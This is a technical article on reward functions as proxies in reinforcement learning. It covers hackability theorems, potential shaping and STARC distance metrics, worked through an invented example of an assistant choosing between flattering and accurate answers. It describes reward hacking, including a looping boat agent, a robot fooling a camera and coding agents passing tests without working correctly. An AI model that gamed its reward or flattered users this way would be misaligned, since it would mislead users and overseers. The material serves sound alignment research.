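# Reward functions as proxies: when a misspecified reward is safe to maximise, and how best to maximise it

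## What it means to call a reward function a proxy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn high rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The method became famous through game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now also use it to train the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents.

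To call a reward function a proxy is to treat it as a measurable stand-in for something the designer wants but has not managed to write down exactly. Introductions to reinforcement learning usually treat the reward as the definition of the task instead. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) take the proxy view in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, reasoning that real tasks are too complex to capture fully in a reward function. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

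### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

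Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ to discount later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its original value. Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so we compare policies by expected return, J(π), the average return over all the trajectories a policy can produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

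There is another way to write J(π), and most of the theory depends on it. For each state and action, take the probability that the agent is in that state and chooses that action at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on, and add these up with the same discounting:

η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

This is the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Now consider the expected reward at step t. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. R(s, a) is the same at every step, so it comes out as a common factor, and what multiplies it is exactly η(s, a):

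J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

The expected return is the dot product of η and R, each written as a list of numbers with one entry per pair. It is therefore linear in each. The policy and the environment affect it only through η, and the goal affects it only through R.

The formula turns policies into geometry. As Karwowski and colleagues set out, the occupancy measures of all policies together form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Finding an optimal policy then amounts to maximising a linear function over that solid. To get from η back to the policy, divide η(s, a) by the total of η over all actions in state s, for every state the policy visits. (Their paper prints an extra factor of 1 − γ in this step; with it the action probabilities would not add up to one.)

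The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For policies π and π′ in a given state, it is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)). It is zero when the two agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that π′ rarely takes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. Developers fit a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the original model to score well on the reward model. They usually add a penalty on the trained model's KL divergence from the original.

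### Definition of the task, or stand-in for it

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which also appears in his standard textbook with Andrew Barto, is the canonical statement of the view that reward defines the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines this hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In 2021 Sutton, with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further and proposed that intelligence, with all its associated abilities, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, disputes in particular their claim that one number can represent combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

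On the strict definitional reading, the reward is the task, so an agent cannot score well and do badly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the race track. People ordinarily judge that the boat failed to race, which presupposes a standard other than the reward. The definitional reading implies instead that the boat did its task very well and that the designers had misunderstood what the task was.

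The reward hypothesis and the proxy view are largely compatible. Sutton claims that for any goal there is some reward function whose maximisation captures it, but the reward function in the training code may not be that one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, thinks of a task and then has to express it to a learning agent, Bob, through reward. Someone who believes that reward can express every task can still expect Alice to make mistakes when she writes the reward function.

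When a reward function is a proxy for the goal rather than its definition, telling an agent to maximise it needs a separate justification. Karwowski and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to maximise without constraint, and how best to maximise one known to be misspecified. They also ask which failures to expect, and remark that the field mostly has no rigorous answers to any of the three questions.

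### How rewards go wrong

A designer who writes a reward by hand can leave something out. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 but writes a reward that counts only the attic. The robot then gets a reward of 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

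The designer can also include every term and get the weights wrong. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the written reward gives 1 for each. It then ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although the owner values them less, at 2.5 against 3. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the same weights would reverse no comparison. Whether a rough reward is harmless therefore depends on numbers that the designer may never have thought about. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when such a reversal exists.

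Getting the weights right is hard because many of the things that matter are difficult to compare. For example, it isn't obvious how many clean rooms would make up for one scuffed wall. Designers also tend to think only of the situations in front of them, which is why inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of the designer's intention rather than a complete statement of it.

Learning the reward from people removes the need to state weights but introduces other errors. A reward model is accurate, at best, on behaviour like that in its training data, and training a policy against it produces other kinds of behaviour. In a case that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which the reward model wrongly rewarded. Human feedback may not even have the form that the model assumes. Abel and colleagues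 point to evidence that people's feedback tends to depend on the agent's whole policy, so a trainer can praise a beginner for an action without praising an expert for the same action in the same state. No function R(s, a) fits such feedback exactly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify a further error that can affect both written and learned rewards. People's judgements mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, a rater may give high marks to answers with many references because she thinks well-referenced answers are more often true. The reward model then learns to reward references for their own sake. It keeps doing so even if her belief is false, or stops being true once the model being trained pads its answers with references.

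A program can also compute the reward, for instance by running a coding agent's software against a set of tests or comparing a final answer with a stored solution. This removes a large source of error, because nobody has to predict a rater's opinion. The usual problem is that the program checks too little. Tests cover particular inputs, so an agent that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs earns full reward for a program that does nothing else right. Security and readability don't affect the reward unless somebody wrote a test for them. Karwowski and colleagues introduce Goodhart's law with an example of this kind, in which exam results track understanding until students have strong enough reasons to cheat. In a similar but older engineering case, researchers who wanted an evolutionary search to produce an oscillator got a circuit that picked up radio signals from the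 oscillators of nearby computers.

Any of these rewards can have missing terms, wrong weights or too narrow a scope, and Pan and co-authors organised their experiments on misspecification around similar categories. Narrow scope is the hardest to avoid deliberately. A designer may want a reward for one small job to avoid writing down everything people care about, but the agent can still affect those other things while doing that job.

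### Does a true reward exist?

Most of the theory compares the proxy with a true reward function, one that would rank policies as the designer wants. Karwowski et al. and Skalse et al. both assume that such a function exists and that it is a Markov reward on a finite set of states and actions. This assumption is false for some goals.

Abel and colleagues consider three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. They prove that, for each of these, some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The four acceptable policies are always going left, right, up or down, and no reward based on position and action ranks exactly those four above all others.

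A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent passes through the same two states in order whatever it does, and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. The acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state: 1 then 2, or 2 then 1. A policy's return is the sum of one contribution from its action in the first state and one from its action in the second, so there are four possible contributions. The two acceptable policies together include each contribution once, and so do the two unacceptable policies, 1 then 1 and 2 then 2. Both pairs therefore have the same total return, so if both acceptable policies reach the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must reach it too.

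Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be a poor sample of the tasks people care about, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real designers meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

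Part of the difficulty comes from what the state leaves out. If the state recorded the agent's previous move, rewarding "same direction as before" would be easy. Bowling and colleagues generalise this point. They start from preferences over histories (or over lotteries between histories) and use the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness (any two options are comparable), transitivity, independence (mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference unchanged) and continuity (given three ranked options, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one). Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function u over histories. The reward at each step can then simply be the change in u that the step brought about. But this reward depends on the whole history, and computing it may require complete memory.

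For a Markov reward Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom. Put the same first step t in front of two histories, and the strength of preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. Together the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a reward r and a discount γ with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. Somebody who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness. A hard limit on expected harm violates independence. Under such a limit, an option that breaks it ranks below a less profitable option that respects it. But if each option is mixed half and half with something very safe, both mixtures may respect the limit, and then the more profitable one ranks higher. Aversion to variance in the total return can violate the fifth axiom, although adding information to the state fixes this. Skalse and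 Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (for example, never losing the ability to return to the start). In each class, Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis itself among three assumptions that the field should relax.

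The proxy view still holds despite these results, and is in one respect stronger, because if no Markov reward expresses the designer's goal on the given states, every reward she could write is a proxy, however well she drafts it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that some reward can still make any chosen deterministic policy optimal, for example by giving +1 when the agent's action matches the policy's and −1 otherwise. This helps only a designer who already knows the right policy, and the reward may not rank other policies as she would, which matters because real training stops short of the optimum. If the four classical axioms hold, she can recover a true reward by including enough history in the state, but this makes the state space far larger. If the goal is a smooth but non-linear function of the occupancy measure, its gradient at the current policy can serve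 as a local reward function that ranks small changes to the policy correctly.

Results that require the true objective to be a dot product with η across the whole polytope do not hold in general. These include comparisons by the angle between two rewards and the guarantees based on them. The empirical pattern in which the true objective rises and then falls as training optimises the proxy requires only a score for each policy by the designer's standards. Regret, the true value lost by not using the best policy, also requires such a score, which may not exist if the designer has incomparable goals.

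### The specification and the trained agent

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about what a trained agent comes to pursue, so it is not a version of the proxy view, though it is easy to mistake for one. He argues that deep reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that value reward for its own sake, because reward acts during training as a signal that strengthens some computations in the network and weakens others. In his test case, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. He restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly in response to rewards and do not plan with a model of the environment.

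Calling a reward function a proxy is a claim about the designer's specification, and it would hold even if the agent were a lookup table. It is separate from claims about what the trained agent values, and either kind of claim can be true without the other. A designer could write a perfect reward, and the trained agent could still end up pursuing something that only correlated with reward during training. Or an assistant trained on user ratings could become a habitual flatterer without caring about ratings. The flattery would still come from a faulty specification, and it would do harm whatever the assistant values.

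Turner's argument does limit how far results about maximising a proxy extend. These results describe policies that achieve high proxy return. Training tends to produce such policies in the situations it covers, which Turner does not deny. But a trained agent may no longer score well on the proxy in new situations, and theorems about proxy-maximising policies would then not apply to it.

### A running example

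This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A user asks an assistant for an opinion on a piece of work, and in a single step the assistant gives a flattering answer, an accurate answer or no answer. The proxy is the user's rating. The true reward is what the answer is worth to the user, which differs between two cases. In case one, flattery is worth a little. In case two, it does damage, and accuracy is worth more.

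| | Flattering answer | Accurate answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (user rating) | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| True reward, case one | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| True reward, case two | −1 | 5 | −4 |

With one state and one step there is nothing to discount, so the occupancy measure is the three action probabilities. The polytope of policies is therefore a triangle with one action at each corner. If the assistant flatters with probability f, answers accurately with probability a and stays silent with probability n, its expected proxy return is 3f + 2a − 5n. The true return is f + 3a − 4n in case one and −f + 5a − 4n in case two.

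The starting policy gives each answer probability one third. Each row of the table sums to zero, so this policy has value 0 under all three rewards. The policy that maximises the proxy always flatters. It scores 3 on ratings, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 3, about 1.1. In case one its true value is 1, which is better than the starting policy but well below the 3 that always answering accurately would achieve. In case two its true value is −1, which is worse than answering at random. The user ratings are the same in both cases, so a designer who has only the ratings cannot tell which case she is in.

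## When a proxy can be maximised without limit

Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no switch from one available policy to another would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. A designer could maximise such a proxy as hard as she liked without ever seeing the true reward. Their paper works out when an unhackable proxy exists. They make no assumptions about how training moves from one policy to the next, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results vary a lot from run to run.

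### Hackable pairs, equivalence and simplification

Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same environment, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, and a set Π of policies. The rewards are a hackable pair on Π if it contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are unhackable if no policy is better than another under R₁ but worse under R₂. Ties are allowed, so two policies may be equally good under R₂ even if one is better under R₁. The definition is symmetric, so it makes no difference which reward is the proxy.

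A pair of rewards is unhackable on Π if the two are equivalent or if either is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they put its policies in the same order, ties included. A reward is trivial on Π if it gives every policy the same return, so it cannot reverse any ranking. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable. A natural candidate is a pair in which one reward is what they call a simplification of the other. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it keeps all of R₁'s ties, never reverses a strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. A designer who leaves out small details presumably hopes that the result simplifies the true reward.

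Unhackability is not transitive. Suppose a coarse score ties policies A and B and puts both above C. The score is unhackable with respect to a reward that ranks A above B above C, and with respect to one that ranks B above A above C. But those two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, so they are hackable with respect to each other. Showing that a proxy is unhackable with respect to another proxy therefore does not show that it is unhackable with respect to the true reward.

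### The cleaning robot

The robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen illustrates the definitions. It can clean or leave each room, so it has eight deterministic policies, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | A reversal, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic against bedroom and kitchen: proxy 1 to 0, true 1 to 2 |
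| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen: proxy 2 to 1, true 2.5 to 3 |

With the proxy 1, 1, 0, if one set of rooms scores higher than another, the gap is at least 1. The kitchen, which the proxy ignores, can add at most 1 to the true value of the lower-scoring set, so the two sets may tie in true value but their order never reverses. The proxy 1, 1, 1 counts rooms. When the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair 2.5, while the best pair is worth 3.5 and all three rooms 4.5. More rooms are always worth more, and the proxy is a simplification of the true reward. The proxy 1, 1, 0 is unhackable but isn't a simplification, because it breaks a tie. The owner values the attic and bedroom as much as the bedroom and kitchen, but the proxy gives them 2 and 1.

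As a rough guide, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single one she keeps. They found no simpler way to get this right than comparing every set of rooms with every other.

Both safe proxies also stop being safe once the robot can randomise, because a small change in probability can reverse the proxy's ranking while barely changing a larger difference in true value. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values 1, 1, 1 and proxy values 1, 1, 0. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with probability 0.9, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Now suppose the true values are 1, 1.5, 2 and the proxy values are 1, 1, 1. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom with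 probability 0.1, scores 1.1 on the proxy but only 1.15 on the true reward.

### Why randomisation makes almost every pair hackable

The main theorem generalises this, assuming finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. A set of policies is open if, around each of its members, it contains every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that member's. Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on Π must be equivalent on Π. The set of all stochastic policies contains many open sets, so the theorem applies to it.

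The proof uses the fact that J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a) is linear in the occupancy measure η. It starts from a policy that takes every action with positive probability in every state. The environment constrains η (for instance, its entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ)). A small enough step from the starting policy's η in any direction these constraints allow gives the occupancy measure of a nearby policy.

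Let r₁ and r₂ be the parts of R₁ and R₂ that lie along the permitted directions. The rest of each reward has no effect on the difference between two policies. A small move v in η then changes the returns by v·r₁ and v·r₂. Neither r₁ nor r₂ is zero, since a zero would make the reward trivial. If r₂ is a positive multiple of r₁, every difference in J₂ is that multiple of the difference in J₁, and the rewards are equivalent. If it isn't, choose

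v = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|

where |r| is the length of r. Writing θ for the angle between r₁ and r₂ (an angle that can also serve as a measure of how far apart two rewards are), we get

v·r₁ = |r₁|(1 − cos θ) > 0 and v·r₂ = −|r₂|(1 − cos θ) < 0

A small step along v raises the first return and lowers the second, so the pair is hackable.

In the example of the flattering assistant, a flattering answer, an accurate answer and no answer had ratings of 3, 2 and −5, and true values in case one of 1, 3 and −4. The formula gives v ≈ (0.29, −0.26, −0.03). The assistant gives more flattering answers, mostly in place of accurate ones, and the ratings rise while the true value falls.

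*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, using the gradients of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction at every policy in an open set, the two returns rank all policies in the same order. This proof does not require the return to be linear in whatever differs between the two cases, so it also applies to an agent that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of how the environment responds.

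### Restricting the set of policies

Reversals occur even among policies that nearly maximise the proxy, not only among poor policies that no competent training method would produce. Consider all policies whose proxy return is within some small ε of the maximum. If a policy that maximises the proxy is changed to choose a random action with tiny probability, its return drops only slightly. The same is true of every policy close enough to the changed one, so the nearly optimal policies contain an open set and the theorem applies to them. For example, always flattering gets a rating of 3, while flattering nine times in ten and answering accurately otherwise gets 2.9. The second policy has the higher true value in both cases, at 1.2 against 1 in case one and −0.4 against −1 in case two.

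The theorem covers nearly deterministic policies for the same reason. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's summary of the work, also counts policies sufficiently close to a given base policy among those covered. Keeping a trained model near the original may limit the damage from a reversal, but it cannot make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that for every reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it. If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial R₂ works. Otherwise, they gradually change R₁ into −R₁ along a path that avoids trivial rewards. This reverses every strict ranking, and each ranking must become a tie before it reverses. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first reward on the path at which some strict ranking becomes a tie,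 and that reward is R₂.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small error in the original statement, which required only two policies with different occupancy measures. Two policies are not enough, because any two non-trivial rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. The occupancy measures must not all lie on one line, so there must be at least three policies.

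The assistant's three deterministic policies are enough for an unhackable proxy to exist. In case one, a rating of 2 for either kind of answer and −4 for silence would be unhackable on those three policies, because it ranks flattery and accuracy equally and keeps silence last. If the assistant can randomise, the same rating is hackable. Always flattering has a rating of 2 and a true reward of 1, while answering accurately nine times in ten and otherwise staying silent has a lower rating, 1.4, but a higher true reward, 2.3.

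Skalse doubts that the result for finite sets will help much in practice, since it essentially involves perturbing the true reward slightly, and a designer who could do that would not need a proxy. The designer also can't freely choose which distinctions to drop. If the cleaning robot's owner decides that the attic doesn't matter once the other two rooms are clean, an additive reward has to give the attic a value of zero, so the attic doesn't matter when the other rooms are dirty either.

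### Equivalent rewards are the exception

The theorem is that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent. People often misreport it, partly because the abstract of the original paper leaves out equivalent rewards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) repeats the abstract's claim as an "if and only if" and concludes that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. This conclusion is false, because doubling the true reward gives a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable.

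A more useful exception is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and pay the agent an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′. A designer might let Φ measure progress towards a goal, so that the agent gets feedback long before it arrives. Over a whole trajectory the discounted extras cancel in neighbouring pairs:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

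The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. The shaped reward can look very different from the original, and may be much easier to learn from, without being hackable.

An equivalent reward has to rank every stochastic policy exactly as the true reward does, so the exception helps only a designer who already has a correct reward and wants a more convenient version of it.

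### From the theorem to a rule about training

The theorem is about the existence of two policies. Turning it into advice against maximising a proxy without limit takes an argument with four premises:

1. The proxy is not equivalent to the true reward, and neither of them is trivial.
2. The policies that training can produce include an open set.
3. Training that pushes the proxy as high as possible may move from the better policy of a reversed pair to the worse one.
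4. The loss may be large enough to outweigh what training had gained.

The conclusion is that nobody should maximise a proxy without limit unless they have separate evidence that doing so will end well. The theorem shows that premises 1 and 2 imply the existence of a reversed pair, but it does not support premises 3 and 4.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for any reward written by hand or learned from people. Almost any error in the weights changes the direction of r, and only scaling and shaping preserve the ordering of all stochastic policies. The premise applies even to a reward for a small job like washing dishes. If the true reward covers everything people care about, the dishwashing reward is a non-equivalent proxy for it, however well it describes dishwashing. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, though they warn against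 drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

Premise 2 is doubtful for a language model, which has far fewer parameters than possible inputs. The policies it can represent therefore form a lower-dimensional subset of all policies, which contains no open set. The gradient argument largely resolves this problem. If the gradients of the two returns with respect to the model's parameters point in different directions at even one setting, some small step from there still raises one return and lowers the other. A proxy would avoid this only if the gradients pointed in the same direction everywhere, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two different rewards.

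Most objections concern the last two premises. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if it is too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold in true value. This would help when the proxy is close to the true reward. If the two never differ by more than d for any state and action, the two returns of any policy differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so a change of policy that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 2d/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

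*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a comparable result for errors in a model of the environment. The result covers only reversals in which both return differences exceed ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is below √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest error in the transition probabilities. To keep this guarantee, an agent that looks twice as far ahead needs a model about four times as accurate.

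So a proxy that is accurate everywhere is fairly safe to maximise, whether or not it is hackable. For a learned reward model, though, the relevant d includes the error on behaviour unlike its training data, and the designer usually doesn't know how large that error is.

Training may also never visit the reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals are harmless because training would never have found the better policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes would not discover how to solve climate change, so it does no harm if the proxy ranks that policy too low. They worry more about simple behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward. An agent may learn it early in training, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as the proxy return climbs further.

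The evidence they cite on how often this happens points both ways. Pan and co-authors built nine settings with misspecified rewards and found reward hacking in five. Improvements in training can also change behaviour abruptly. For example, better-tuned training of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. These results make premise 3 a reasonable default for a new system, though evidence about that particular system can overturn it.

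A deployer who ships only one policy might not care how the proxy ranks the others. In a similar spirit, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. (A later definition of reward hacking also uses comparison with a reference policy.) If the proxy ranks its optimum strictly above the reference, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair on this set only when the optimum is worse than the reference by the true reward. Suppose the reference is the assistant's random starting policy, which has a value of 0. Always flattering has a true value of 1 in case one, so the pair is unhackable, and −1 in case two, so it is hackable.

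This is a sensible standard for deployment, but it requires a way to judge the final policy that doesn't rely on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues similarly advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### Sharing an optimal policy

If training reliably reached the maximum of the proxy, a designer could require much less than unhackability. It would be enough for every policy that maximises the proxy to also maximise the true reward. Sharing one optimal policy is not enough, because training may reach another policy that ties for the highest proxy reward but has a lower true reward. An unhackable proxy always shares at least one optimal policy with the true reward, but it can still have such ties. For example, the rating that gives 2 to both kinds of answer is unhackable on the three deterministic policies,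 but maximising it may still produce an assistant that always flatters.

Sharing an optimum is a far weaker condition because it concerns only the top of the ranking. Suppose users rated flattering answers 2, accurate answers 3 and silence −5. Accuracy would be the best policy by both the ratings and the true reward in both cases, but the pair would still be hackable. In case two, an assistant that answers accurately four times in five and otherwise stays silent has an average rating of 1.4 and a true reward of 3.2, while one that always flatters has a rating of 2 and a true reward of −1. Training that moved from the first to the second would do serious harm. If it continued, it would reach always answering accurately, which has a true reward of 5, so the danger with a shared optimum is stopping too soon.

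Training does not have to reach the exact maximum. With these ratings, moving probability from accuracy to flattery lowers the true value in case two by six times as much as it lowers the rating, and moving it to silence lowers the true value by only a little more than the rating. A policy within ε of the best possible rating is therefore within 6ε of the best true value. A similar bound holds in any finite environment where the proxy has a single optimal policy that is also optimal for the true reward, although the factor can be very large. Reversals still exist among nearly optimal policies, as the theorem implies, but they shrink as training approaches the maximum.

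A designer can't easily tell whether the condition holds unless she already knows the best policy. The best policy also depends on the environment, so two rewards that share an optimum in training may no longer share one after deployment, when an action becomes possible that earns a high proxy reward but not a high true reward.

The assistant's original ratings of 3, 2 and −5 meet neither condition. They rank flattery above accuracy, while the true reward ranks accuracy above flattery in both cases. Two deterministic policies are therefore enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, and the two rewards have different optimal policies. Moving a probability p from accurate to flattering answers raises the expected rating by p and lowers the true value by 2p in case one and 6p in case two. Full maximisation still beats the random starting policy in case one but not in case two. Neither condition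 distinguishes the two cases, because each depends only on whether the rewards disagree and not on how much.

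## How to measure the distance between a proxy and the true reward

A designer needs to measure how far the ratings are from the true reward to tell case one of the running example from case two. Subtracting one reward from the other is the simplest measure, but it gives misleading results.

### Why subtraction misleads

One way to measure the distance between two rewards is to write each as a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other and take the length of the result. For the ratings (3, 2, −5) and the true values in case two (−1, 5, −4), the difference is (4, −3, −1), with length 5.1. But multiplying the ratings by ten moves them about 55 away from the originals without changing how they rank policies. Dividing the original ratings by 100 gives a reward that is only 0.12 away from its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani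 and colleagues, 2023) makes both objections to this measure in general form.

Potential shaping causes the same problem because it can change nearly every entry of a reward without changing how the reward ranks policies. If the reward also depends on the next state, a designer can redistribute reward among the possible next states without affecting the ranking, as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a fixed environment, positive rescaling, potential shaping and this redistribution are the only changes that preserve the order of all policies. A good distance should be zero when two rewards differ only by these three changes, and positive otherwise.

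### The projected angle

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle θ between r₁ and r₂, the projections of the two rewards onto the directions in which the occupancy measure can move. They call it the projected angle, and its cosine is

cos θ = (r₁·r₂) / (|r₁| |r₂|)

The projection removes the effect of shaping, and dividing by the lengths removes the effect of scale. An angle of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180 degrees means the rankings are reversed. At 90 degrees, a small step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest leaves the true return unchanged. Two rewards drawn at random in a large environment are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

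In the running example, changing the policy moves probability between answers, so the changes in the three probabilities sum to zero. The projection therefore subtracts each reward's average, which is already zero, and leaves the rewards unchanged. In case two the dot product is 3·(−1) + 2·5 + (−5)·(−4) = 27 and the lengths are √38 and √42, so cos θ is 0.68 and the angle is 47.5 degrees. In case one the dot product is 29 and the lengths are √38 and √26, so the angle is 22.7 degrees.

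### What the STARC bounds guarantee

The projected angle belongs, up to constant factors, to a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues call STARC metrics, for Standardised Reward Comparison. To compute one, replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. Then divide by its size, and measure the distance between the two results. One way to get the representative is to fix any policy π, write V(s) for its expected return from state s, and replace the reward with

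E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

This is the expected gain from taking action a once and then following π, rather than following π from the start. The version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, the halved distance is sin(θ/2), which is 0.20 in case one and 0.40 in case two.

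The main theorem bounds the damage. Let J₁ be the true return, J₂ the proxy return and d the distance between the two rewards. In any given environment there is a constant U such that, whenever a change from π to π′ does not lower the proxy return,

J₁(π) − J₁(π′) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

The loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is therefore at most U times the distance for every change of policy that the proxy permits, including a jump to the proxy's maximum. A second theorem gives a matching lower bound, with a positive constant L such that some permitted change loses at least L times the distance. A small distance is thus necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any two metrics that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors.

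The running example behaves as we would expect from the bounds. In both cases, the worst permitted change is from always answering accurately to flattering seven times in eight and otherwise staying silent. The rating is 2 before and after the change, but the true reward falls by 2.6 out of a possible 7 (38 per cent) in case one and by 6.4 out of a possible 9 (71 per cent) in case two.

The theorems prove that U and L exist, but a designer who doesn't know U can't convert a distance into a percentage. If U were 50, even a distance of 0.02 would guarantee nothing. Training may also never make the worst permitted change. With ratings of 2, 3 and −5, the angle in case two is 34 degrees, yet full maximisation loses nothing because the two rewards share an optimum. With the original ratings, the angle in case one is smaller, at 23 degrees, but full maximisation loses 2.

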